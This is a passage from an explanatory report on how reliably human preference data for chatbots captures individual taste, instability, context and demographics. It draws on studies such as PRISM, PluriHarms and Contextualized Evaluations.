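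### How many conversations reveal a person's taste?

Measuring what a particular person likes is much harder than showing that people differ. Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into two random halves, estimated the weight the person gave to length in each half, and correlated the two estimates across people. If the estimates were accurate, people with a high weight in one half would also have a high weight in the other. The correlation was 0.018, practically zero.

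This is consistent with the personal spread, because three conversations contain very little information about a person's tastes. Even when simulated participants' tastes differed by exactly the estimated amount, the correlation between halves was only 0.044.

The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, shows how much more data would help. If r is the correlation between two records of the same length, the reliability of a record k times as long is

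k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A reliability of 0.5 means that half the variation in people's estimated weights reflects real differences between them, and the other half is noise. With r = 0.044, reaching 0.5 requires about 22 times as much data as each half contained (0.956 / 0.044). Each half contained about three conversations, so each person would need about 65. A reliability of 0.8, which is better suited to decisions about individuals, would take about 260. Weights estimated from a participant's full record of about six conversations have a reliability of only 0.08.

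These totals are calculated from the simulated correlation, and Chen and colleagues don't report them. Using the observed correlation of 0.018 instead would raise the figure of 65 to about 160, though a correlation that small is hard to distinguish from zero. The calculation assumes that people's tastes don't change and that future conversations resemble PRISM's, with about four responses to rate in each opening turn. A developer who showed people pairs of responses that differed only in length could learn the same thing much faster.

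### What people asked for and what they rewarded

Asking people what they want is quicker, but Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the priorities people stated in the survey and the attributes they later said had guided their choices. They suggest that people may find it hard to describe their preferences in the abstract, that none of the models may have met their standards, or that a priority may never have come up, for instance if someone who cares about safety only asks for recipes.

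People also seem to raise different concerns when they describe AI in general than when they explain a choice. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared what PRISM participants wrote in the survey with the reasons HelpSteer2 annotators gave for their preferences. Words about tone appeared in 25.5% of PRISM records but only 3.6% of HelpSteer2 records, and words about fairness appeared in 11.5% of PRISM records and 0.7% of HelpSteer2 records. The people and tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

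Chen and colleagues showed that the apparent gap between what people say and what they reward depends heavily on how researchers measure the attributes. They first tested whether the text measure of an attribute had a stronger effect on ratings among people who gave that attribute high priority relative to their other priorities. The average difference was 0.08 rating points for each standard deviation of priority, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they replaced the text measures with each model's reputation, meaning how other participants had rated its winning responses on that attribute, the average rose to 0.93. People who said they cared about factuality gave higher ratings to models that others found factual, even though they never saw the others' ratings.

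The most likely reason is that most of the text measures don't capture what readers notice. For example, a response that names the wrong president has as many capitalised words as one that names the right one. The count of names and numbers in a response was almost unrelated to how factual participants found it, and length predicted this better. Cautionary phrases were likewise unrelated to how safe participants found a response.

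General quality doesn't explain the result either. If people with high standards simply preferred better models, a priority on safety should also predict higher ratings for models with a reputation for, say, creativity. But the average effect for mismatched priorities and reputations like these was −0.06. The comparison with text measures does unfairly favour reputations, which contain less noise because they average many people's judgements. Reputations also come only from responses that somebody had already chosen.

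The effect of reputation was also weakest for values. When all the measures were analysed together, the effect was 1.50 for helpfulness and 1.43 for fluency, but 0.17 for reflecting the user's values, with a standard error of 0.29. This makes sense, because two people can agree about which model writes well even if a model that reflects one person's values may offend the other. Other people's opinions are therefore a poor measure of whether a response matches your values.

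Participants' specific requests were more informative about the weight they gave to length than their relative priorities from the survey, which didn't detectably predict it. A search of participants' open feedback found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of them and at least one for longer answers from 24%. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less weight to length, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in how often they asked. Requests from earlier conversations alone predicted nearly as large a drop (0.68 points), so people weren't just explaining ratings they had already given.

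This finding is encouraging, since the search rules were crude. The researchers estimate that the rules missed about four in five requests, and that about a quarter of those they flagged were mistakes. It is puzzling, though, that requests didn't detectably predict the weight on length in the same conversation, where one might expect the closest match. Part of the reason may be that the feedback covered the whole conversation, while the ratings came from its first turn.

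The reasons people gave for their choices were less useful for judging whether length influenced them. People who said they chose a response because it was factual had usually also rated it as factual, but such reasons were only weakly related to measurable differences between the responses. A reader may honestly report choosing the more informative answer without realising that it seemed informative partly because it was longer.

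### Predicting the next choice

If people's tastes differ, information about a person should help predict which response they prefer. Chen and colleagues tested this on participants with at least four conversations. Their pooled model had a held-out accuracy of 65.8%. They then added one kind of personal information at a time.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in held-out accuracy, percentage points |
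|---|---|
| Requests and complaints from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Feature weights fitted to the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities combined with text measures | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| A more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 points means getting about one more pair right in every 800. Requests and complaints were the only personal information tested that gave a gain whose 95% interval excluded zero (0.02 to 0.24), and the researchers didn't correct for making twelve comparisons. The more flexible pooled model gained over eight times as much. It combines many small decision trees, so it can learn, for example, that twenty extra words improve a very short answer more than a long one.

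Adding demographics and experience with AI lowered accuracy, with an interval from −0.85 to −0.26. New information can lower accuracy when a model learns patterns from one group of people that don't hold for others. With about 1,300 participants and many possible combinations of traits and features, some patterns will occur by chance. This way of using demographics failed on this dataset, but a method that learned fewer patterns might not have lowered accuracy.

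The small gains fit the reliability figures, because a model can't make good use of preferences measured so badly. Many personal differences also don't change which response wins, as with the two readers who disagreed about warmth but both chose the list. Personal weights slightly improved predictions of ratings, but not of which response a person would prefer. *PRISM-X* (2026) invited 530 of the participants back and also found that fine-tuning models on individuals' preferences brought only marginal gains over fine-tuning on pooled preferences.

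### Did values affect the ratings?

The reanalysis can hardly detect disagreements about values, although Kirk and colleagues set out to collect them. Its closest measure is the similarity between a response and the participant's description of their own values. A language model converts both texts into lists of numbers, which are then compared. If people liked responses that matched their values and this measure captured the match, its weight would be clearly positive. It was 0.83 points in the opening turn and −0.01 in later turns.

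But this kind of similarity mostly reflects a text's topic, and depends much less on which side the text takes. Arguments for and against euthanasia share most of their vocabulary, so they would be about equally similar to a participant's statement that life is sacred. Most participants also wrote about general virtues such as honesty, hard work and empathy, which don't settle many political questions. We would therefore expect a weight near zero even if participants cared a great deal about the position a response took. The 21 models also expressed a fairly narrow range of values, so participants had few chances to choose between opposing ones.

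The analysis leaves about three-quarters of the variation in ratings within conversations unexplained. Some of this is noise, and some comes from qualities that word counts can't measure, such as whether an answer is correct. Disagreements about values would also be part of the unexplained variation, because none of the twelve features records what a response says about abortion or immigration.

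## How much disagreement is not a stable preference?

Some disagreement may come from answers that people wouldn't repeat if asked again. Zhang and colleagues read a split vote as a sign that annotators had sensible reasons to differ. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (earlier titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should first check whether the votes express preferences at all. If they don't, better ways of combining or personalising them won't help.

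### Four kinds of answer

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. For many people on many issues, the correlation was close to zero. They had given non-attitudes, which are answers without a stable opinion behind them, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

In the second kind of answer, a constructed preference, the person does weigh the options, but using whatever considerations come to mind at the time. Different wording can bring different considerations to mind. For example, people choose differently when a 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate. The third kind, a measurement artefact, comes from the task, as when someone misreads a response or misunderstands the scale. A genuine preference stays the same over time and when the question is reworded, predicts what the person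 does, and fits their related attitudes.

One type of artefact is very stable. Suppose annotators must pick the more helpful reply to someone who has just lost their job. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and picks the reply that explains unemployment benefits. Another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and picks the reply that consoles. A third takes it to mean actionable and picks the list of next steps. All three would choose the same way next month, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such annotators may have the same values and disagree only about a word, in which case the developer should fix the instructions rather than personalise the chatbot.

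Whether a choice shows a real preference depends on whose request it is. If the person who lost the job is the one choosing, and wants to be consoled, their choice does show a real preference.

### Changed ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in PRISM by finding people who had rated very similar exchanges at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs, about 20% of the similar pairs, and 27% of the annotators they could test had at least one. But in 71 of the 136, the prompts or responses differed slightly, so the person may have noticed the difference. The team then kept only the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were the same, and labelled each by hand.

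| Label | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 points | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 points | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 31.0 points | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | 22.0 points | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

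The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the large inconsistencies. We can't tell from this what share of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes, because nobody coded the cases in which people gave similar ratings twice.

The labels also depend heavily on the subject of the exchange. The coders asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the subject, and decided that nobody could about a greeting. They therefore labelled all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 that were subjective, value-laden or task-based, so the pattern partly reflects the coding rules. Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, far too few to draw conclusions about values.

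Many of these ratings may also have been given on the same occasion, because Kirk and colleagues showed participants two replies from the same model at each later turn. The person who rated two copies of the same "You're welcome!" reply 100 and 50 may have moved one slider just to choose between them.

### Which annotators count as inconsistent?

The other dataset Ghafouri and colleagues used comes from *PLURIHARMS*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They rated prompts rather than AI responses, and nobody rated the same prompt twice.

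Without repeats, the closest available test was to compare prompts that made the same request in different words. Across three such pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about reverse-engineering an app, and 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

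The app questions are the best evidence of instability. Their average ratings were almost equal (48 and 49), so increases by some annotators offset decreases by others. The reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65. One asked how to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the other asked how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. An annotator might reasonably find the first more sinister. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and others might have decided differently.

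In four more pairs, that researcher judged one prompt clearly worse than the other. Annotators rated the milder prompt more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. It is hard to think of a moral view that would produce those ratings.

The paper's most striking results use a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme,

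inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected among the same number of their ratings picked at random

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Annotators with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above the median, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and their average rating was −0.65. On this reading, inconsistent annotators are also more permissive, so including them makes harmful prompts look safer than they are. The team then simulated panels of five annotators, who labelled a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of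 prompts.

The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by about 6.6 points. In the appendix, 17 labels flip (11% of 150 prompts) when only the more consistent half remains, and another 11 flip when only the less consistent half remains. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may add the two. We don't know how many labels would flip if someone removed half the annotators at random. It could be quite a few, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts.

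A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from benign to plainly harmful. For example, six prompts about self-harm might range from a question about first aid to a request for instructions. Suppose one annotator rates them 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 and 95, and another rates them 90, 92, 95, 95, 98 and 100. If the variance among random ratings is 900 for both, their ratios are 0.88 and 0.02. The first annotator is more permissive and looks far less consistent, but may just have noticed that the prompts differ, and both annotators might give the same ratings next month.

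The ratio's variance was also more than four times as large between themes (0.036) as between annotators (0.008). That would make sense if the ratio depends largely on how different the prompts in a theme are. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove people who make finer distinctions or hold more permissive values, and the remaining ratings would look more reliable only because fewer views were left.

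Li and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same 15,000 ratings. They argue that systematic disagreement "is not simply 'noise'", since annotators' traits predicted some of it. The two claims are compatible, because a rating can reflect both a lasting view and a good deal of chance. But PluriHarms has only one rating per person and prompt, so it can't show how much each contributes.

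### The same moral choice, several times

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient's description covered eight features, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list, dependent children, drinking and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons and came about two days after the previous one. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

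Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, these 404 departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less stable when the features were split more evenly, two against two or four against four. They also agreed less with each other on the comparisons where their own answers were less stable.

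The 20% instability is worse than it sounds, because guessing at random would produce only 34% instability for a person with three sessions, not 50%. Whichever answer a person gives more often counts as their preference, so someone who tossed a coin on each of six showings would still match it 66% of the time on average.

People can give different answers without changing their values. When considerations conflict, the gap between the options is often small, and a little random error can change the choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, narrowing the gap from 3 points to 1 raises the chance of choosing the lower-rated option from 5% to 27%.

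But some people's priorities do seem to have shifted. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The models for two sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Many of the more stable participants also relied increasingly on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they believed, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. A developer would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but choices alone don't show which it was.

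The participants compared two short lists of facts about patients, not two AI responses, and the options didn't differ in length or tone. Most people also have no experience of allocating kidneys, though they have some of reading answers that are too long. The study shows how unstable moral choices can be in a careful experiment, but its percentages may not apply to chatbots.

Unstable answers could easily produce disagreement. Suppose four annotators all usually prefer the same response, but each independently chooses the other one 6% of the time. They won't all agree on 22% of pairs, or on 59% if each chooses the other response 20% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref's pairs, which also had four annotators each. Their definition is stricter, because at least one annotator must have a significant preference, so the figures aren't directly comparable.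 Finding a plausible reason for each disagreement doesn't rule out unstable answers as the cause.

Chance probably can't explain all the disagreement either, since Chen and colleagues fitted a model to PRISM and found that people's preferences for response length varied more than chance alone would produce.

### A test that could separate them

The way to find out is to show the same pairs of responses to the same people again. Let m be the average chance, across people, that someone chooses response A, and let V be the variance of that chance from person to person. If each answer is independent given the person's own chance, then

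chance that two different people disagree = 2m(1 − m)

chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions = 2m(1 − m) − 2V

The difference, 2V, is the part of the disagreement that lasts. In the earlier example, 80 out of 100 people chose A. This could happen because 80 people always choose A and 20 always choose B, or because all 100 choose A four times out of five. In both cases, two different people disagree 32% of the time. Asking everyone the same question a second time distinguishes the two cases, because a person's two answers never differ in the first case but differ 32% of the time in the second.

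The test would be most useful if it included pairs that differ only in length and pairs that differ only in the values they express. Here are some invented results:

| Pair of responses | Two people disagree | One person switches | Lasting disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short or long | 42% | 10% | 32 points |
| Permissive or cautious | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

If each person answered only once, people would seem to disagree more about values than about length. Asking them again shows that their lasting disagreement is larger about length than about values.

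There are two reasons to expect preferences about values to be less stable than preferences about style. Questions about values often involve conflicts between good considerations, such as a teenager's safety and a parent's authority, and such conflicts made the kidney choices less stable. A reader may also never have considered whether a chatbot should remain neutral on some local controversy, but can immediately see that one response is three times as long as the other.

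Not every value is unstable, though. Someone with a firm view on abortion would probably always reject a response that contradicts it. Even in the kidney study, moral choices were fairly stable when most considerations favoured the same choice. The weight people give to a response's length also changes. In PRISM, it varied as much between one person's conversations as between people, though the prompts also differed. Instability is likely to be worst among people who feel torn or have never thought about the question. A developer who mistakes these people's answers for convictions may personalise a chatbot around views its users don't hold.

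No published study seems to have tested whether people's choices about the length of AI responses are more or less stable than their choices about values. Ghafouri and colleagues list as an open question whether validity matters more for value-laden judgements than for factual tasks, but they describe how to collect the data. For a basic check, they suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, preferably in another session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. For a research-grade check, they suggest repeating 20–30% of items after one or two weeks and also varying the wording and order.

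If people are asked again too soon, they may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make a non-attitude look stable. After a long wait, their opinion or situation may have changed, so a real preference could look unstable. Repeating some pairs within a session and others weeks later would help separate careless errors from slower changes. Keswani and colleagues collected both kinds of repeat, but their stability measure combines them.

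Even with a perfect repeat test, the three annotators who disagree about what "helpful" means would seem to have different values. To detect this, researchers would have to ask them to rate separately how informative, supportive and actionable each response was. If the annotators agreed on all of those ratings but still chose different responses, they would either be interpreting "helpful" differently or wanting different things, and the researchers would need to ask them which.

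## How much disagreement comes from the user's situation?

Asking someone the same question twice shows whether their preference lasts. Researchers can test whether a disagreement comes from context by supplying the facts that a prompt leaves out and seeing whether people then agree.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to change a bicycle tyre and gets two answers, one of 60 words and one of 300. A cyclist stuck at the roadside probably wants the shorter one, but the same cyclist planning to do the job at home probably wants the longer one, with a list of tools and a warning about pinching the inner tube.

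Annotators see only the question, so they have to imagine the situation. Say the short answer is worth 2 points more at the roadside and 2 points less in the evening, and half of the annotators imagine each. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives:

| What the annotators know | Choose the 60-word answer | Two annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 50% | 50% |
| The cyclist is at the roadside | 88% | 21% |
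| The cyclist is planning the evening | 12% | 21% |

Here 29 of the 50 points of disagreement come from annotators guessing at the user's situation. The test works best with both situations. With only one, annotators might agree more just because a longer description makes them read more carefully, but careful reading wouldn't explain why they switch answers when the situation changes. The added facts also mustn't include the preference itself. Telling annotators that the cyclist likes short answers would make them agree more without showing how much of the disagreement came from missing context.

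### What an annotator has to guess

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, describe a user as someone who starts with an intent and writes a prompt that expresses only part of it. An annotator infers the intent from the prompt and then judges the responses against it. The value of a response to an ambiguous prompt is therefore an average:

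value of response = sum over contexts z of (probability of z given the prompt) × (value of the response in z)

A reward model can misestimate what people want in each context or how likely each context is. Pitis and colleagues prove that its total error is at most a weighted sum of these two errors. For example, a model might correctly predict how much each cyclist prefers each answer, but estimate that 80% of people who ask are at the roadside when only half are. It would favour the short answer by 1.2 points (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2), although the true average gap is zero.

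A user's context includes lasting circumstances, such as being a bicycle mechanic or having arthritis, and temporary ones, such as having a puncture ten miles from home. An annotator judging someone else's prompt must guess both, since a mechanic and a beginner stuck at the roadside need different answers. Users judging their own prompts know both, at least while the temporary circumstances last.

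### Giving evaluators the missing facts

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tried this with 1,881 benchmark prompts that three language models all judged to need more context. The models wrote an average of about nine follow-up questions for each prompt, with several possible answers to each question. For someone baking their first pumpkin pie, the questions covered dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available. One consistent set of answers then served as the context.

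The team compared three arrangements, in which the context went to nobody, to the evaluators only, or to both the evaluators and the chatbots writing the responses. Under each arrangement, human evaluators judged 100 examples for each of three pairs of chatbots, with three people per example. They could choose either response or call a tie.

The second arrangement is closest to the bicycle test because the chatbots still answer the bare prompt. Agreement, measured as the average share of evaluators who gave the most common answer, rose from 66–71% to 71–75%. The gains for the three pairs were 4.3, 5.3 and 2.7 points, none statistically significant. When the chatbots also had the context, the gains over the first arrangement were 5.3, 8.7 and 3.0 points, and only the 8.7-point gain was significant.

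These scores are hard to interpret, because two matching answers out of three already give 67%. But the published agreement scores and win rates together imply how often all three evaluators gave the same answer:

| Who had the context | All three gave the same answer | All three gave different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 26% | 18% |
| Evaluators only | 31% | 11% |
| Evaluators and chatbots | 36% | 11% |

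Three people choosing between two responses at random would all pick the same one 25% of the time, or less often if they also called some ties. So without context, these evaluators were unanimous only slightly more often than by chance. Even with context, they disagreed about roughly two-thirds of the examples.

Context can settle a disagreement only if one response fits the context better. When the two responses met different numbers of the stated requirements, informed evaluators agreed more, at 79% to 82%.

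Language model judges gained 8 to 11 points when only they had the context, and every gain was significant. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the models check explicit requirements more systematically than people do. That makes the models more consistent, but it is weak evidence about whether users with the same needs would agree.

### Did the context change which chatbot won?

It did for human evaluators, but only when the chatbots also had the context:

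| Share of examples each chatbot won | Nobody had context | Evaluators only | Evaluators and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40% / 49% | 41% / 51% | 53% / 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 59% / 38% | 46% / 36% | 56% / 24% |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 39% / 54% | 37% / 50% | 49% / 34% |

In the last column, GPT-4o and Gemma overtook the models they were compared with, presumably because they used the extra information better. Evaluators who had the context still preferred the same chatbots as before when the responses were written without it, so the change doesn't show that people had misjudged the original responses. However, the language-model judges reversed all three rankings when they had the context and the chatbots didn't, although one pair had been almost level.

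Evaluators also relied less on style once they had context. They explained their choices, and a language model sorted the explanations into surface reasons (such as tone, formatting and length) and content reasons (such as relevance and correctness). The share of surface reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. This may be because people rely more on style when they don't know what the asker needs.

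However, the study's design may have caused some of this drop. Informed evaluators first had to mark whether each response met each requirement, which probably made them more likely to mention the requirements afterwards. The context also often included what this report counts as style or values, because the follow-up questions could cover the length, tone and format the user wanted, and even political views. An evaluator who chose a short answer because the user had asked for one could cite "context adherence", which counted as a content reason. The gains in agreement therefore come from learning about a user's situation, tastes and sometimes values together, and facts about the situation alone might have increased agreement less.

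### Preferences that reverse

Malaviya and colleagues gave each prompt only one context in this experiment, so they couldn't check whether people's preferences reversed when the context changed. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset to test this. They had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses to the same prompt, with two scenarios that each favour a different response. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response with nutritional facts should be preferred if the essay is for a nutrition class, and the one about the food industry if it is for a business competition.

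In a blind check of 100 samples, human judgements matched the intended choice 95% of the time when the judges knew the scenario. This shows how strongly one decisive fact can influence a choice, but not how often real disagreements depend on such a fact. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the responses to differ in exactly the way the scenario made important, which left little room for taste or values to affect the choice.

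Without a scenario, reward models can do no better than chance on this dataset. With one, a large version of Llama 3 chose correctly 81% of the time, and a smaller model that the team trained on similar examples reached 96%. But models don't always use the context they are given. On another benchmark, a small version of Llama 3 still chose the normally better response 87% of the time when instructed to reward bad responses.

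The gains were also much smaller on 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). GPT-4 guessed a plausible context for each vote from the prompt and the two responses. Accuracy rose by 1 to 8 points, depending on the reward model, and the team's own model improved only from 77% to 78%. The team's model reached 91% when GPT-4 saw the vote before writing the context, but a context written that way can reveal the vote. The voters' actual situations were unknown, so the experiment can't show how many votes those situations would explain.

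### Lasting circumstances and single occasions

Pitis and colleagues also tested whether a single profile of a user could predict that user's choices across many prompts. GPT-4 Turbo chose responses on behalf of five invented users, and the team's model predicted those choices correctly 53% of the time without a profile and 80% with one. It was right 96% of the time when it had the scenario behind a particular prompt. Knowing the scenario may help predict a single choice more than knowing the user's profile does. However, no real users made the choices, and the comparison favours scenarios because the team built the response pairs around them.

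Lasting circumstances can still matter a great deal. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a language model rate the safety of chatbots' advice on health and money. The average rating fell from about 5 out of 7 to about 3 when the model was given information showing that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of low income, isolation or chronic illness. When the user's prompt included five facts about them, the rating rose, but only to almost 4. The researchers didn't compare the model's ratings with people's, and the ratings measured safety rather than preference. So the study shows that the same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another, but not that the two would choose different responses.

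Chatbots can also mistake a temporary situation for a lasting one. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used a language model to extract lasting facts about users from their conversations, then asked annotators whether the conversations supported them. Where annotators were uncertain, the most common problem (54% of cases) was overgeneralisation, such as concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French". A chatbot that answered the cyclist at the roadside and stored "prefers short answers" would make the same mistake, and would answer too briefly that evening.

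### Judging other people's prompts

If outsiders guess a user's situation wrongly, their preferences should differ from the user's own. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) compared outsiders' satisfaction ratings with those of 51 people who had discussed their own questions with a human playing the search assistant. The ratings partly matched but also differed considerably. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) likewise reports that human judges often struggle to predict the answer another person would give.

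Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on responses to their own prompts. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compares some of these votes with experts' votes on the same responses. Visitors and experts agreed 72% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The paper attributes most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

That may be right, but experts can also agree with each other because they share a wrong guess. Two experts might both assume the cyclist is at home and choose the 300-word answer, while the cyclist, who is at the roadside, voted for the 60-word one. The agreement rates would look the same whether the visitors made errors or the experts guessed wrong. Asking the visitors why they disagreed with the experts would help distinguish errors from unstated needs.

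### Real users with their own situations

More recent work avoids the guessing by having people judge responses to their own questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged pairs of responses to questions they had recently asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both responses, but for one it also received facts about the person from a profile of their background, preferences and recent experiences.

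With ordinary instructions, people preferred the informed response 39% of the time and the uninformed one 42% of the time, and rated the rest about equal. If missing facts explained most preferences, they should usually have preferred the informed response. When the instructions told the model to use personal facts wherever possible, people preferred the informed response 35% of the time and the uninformed one 49%. People preferred the informed responses more often than the uninformed ones from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the uninformed ones by almost two to one.

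People's situations may still have mattered. A chatbot can be told that someone is a nurse and use the fact clumsily, or mention it where it adds nothing. For each person, the researchers also selected the 15 pairs in which the facts had changed the response most, so the percentages don't describe ordinary conversations.

They then fitted a model to the clear preferences. More headings and greater length had the strongest weights, ahead of how relevant the personal facts were to the question. Features unrelated to the use of personal facts predicted 67.0% of choices, features about personal facts predicted 62.5%, and both together predicted 72.8%. Always choosing the uninformed response would have been right 55% of the time. So the use of personal facts affected people's choices, but so did form and general quality. As in PRISM, some of the weight on length may reflect useful information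 rather than style.

### What remains after context

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from taste, and when outsiders judge for someone else, that taste may be their own rather than the user's. An annotator who knows everything about the cyclist's evening may still choose the short answer because they dislike long ones. Zhang, Liu and August gave three annotators relevant facts about a real user and asked how much better a personalised response was than a generic one. Their agreement was modest (weighted kappa of 0.31). However, the prompts weren't the user's own and the facts described only lasting attributes, so the annotators still had to imagine the situation behind each prompt.

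More context can even reduce agreement. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human judges agreed on 94% of comparisons for ordinary prompts but only 40% for prompts personalised to a particular user. The sample was very small, so the figures are unreliable. But the paper's explanation is plausible: judges had to read longer responses, keep track of more requirements and take the view of someone whose preferences they might not share.

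Evaluators may also disagree because their values differ. Two evaluators could know the teenager's age, the local law and the parents' wishes, and still disagree about whether a chatbot should approve of the glass of wine at the family dinner. None of these experiments separates such cases from differences in taste.

Instability is the only part of the remainder that any of the studies measured directly. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Some of the other 32% may have been ties the second time rather than reversals. The participants were judging responses to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess anyone else's situation, but after three days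 some may no longer have needed the answer.

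## Do demographics predict which response a person prefers?

A developer often doesn't know what a user is doing or what they believe, but may know their age, gender or country. These traits could help predict the user's style preferences, context and values. For example, a 70-year-old may prefer plainer formatting than a 20-year-old, is more likely to be asking about a pension, and may hold different views on religion. Giving a model such traits so that it can predict a person's preferences is called sociodemographic conditioning.

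### Three ways to use a person's traits

The simplest way to predict preferences from demographics is to put the user's traits in the prompt. A developer describes the user to a language model, say as a 42-year-old woman with a college degree, and the model predicts which response she would prefer. This requires no training, but it relies on whatever the model already associates with such people. A developer can also train the model on many people's choices, with their traits included in the text, so that it learns from data how traits relate to preferences.

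Another way is to train a separate reward model for each group, such as each country. Each model can learn any pattern in its group's choices, but it has only that group's data to learn from.

The third way is to fit one model with an adjustment for each group. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, did this for HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 chatbots by the recruitment company Prolific. For a given person, the advantage of chatbot A over chatbot B is

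advantage = (strength of A − strength of B) + (age term + ethnicity term + politics term) / √3

Each term measures how much more the person's group favours A over B than people do on average. In the earlier model of ratings, these terms correspond to the part of the personal deviations that everyone in a group shares, so they leave out differences between people of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

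### How a real difference can predict almost nothing

Suppose 55% of one group prefer the longer of two answers, compared with 45% of a second group of equal size. In a survey of 1,000 people from each group, the 10-point difference would be more than four times its standard error, so researchers could be confident it was real. But a model using group to predict each person's preference would choose "longer" for everyone in the first group and "shorter" for everyone in the second. It would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% without information about group.

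To see how much of the disagreement the groups explain, count a choice of the longer answer as 1 and the shorter as 0:

total variance = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

variance between groups = 0.05² = 0.0025

share explained by group = 0.0025 / 0.25 = 1%

The other 99% of the variance lies between people in the same group, or between one person's choices on different occasions. If people switched answers 30% of the time when asked again, the variance of their lasting preferences would be 0.10 by the repeat test described earlier, and the groups would explain only 2.5% of it. Much larger group differences would be useful for prediction. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other preferred the same response, group membership would predict choices with 70% accuracy and explain 16% of the total variance.

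A difference between groups can also have no effect on accuracy. If 75% of one group and 65% of another group of the same size prefer the longer answer, the best guess for everyone is "longer". That guess is right 70% of the time, whether or not the model is given each person's group.

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern in group averages holds for the individuals in the group. In the 55–45 example, if a developer gave each group the answer its majority preferred, 45% of the people in each group would get the answer they liked less.

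### Which groups differ?

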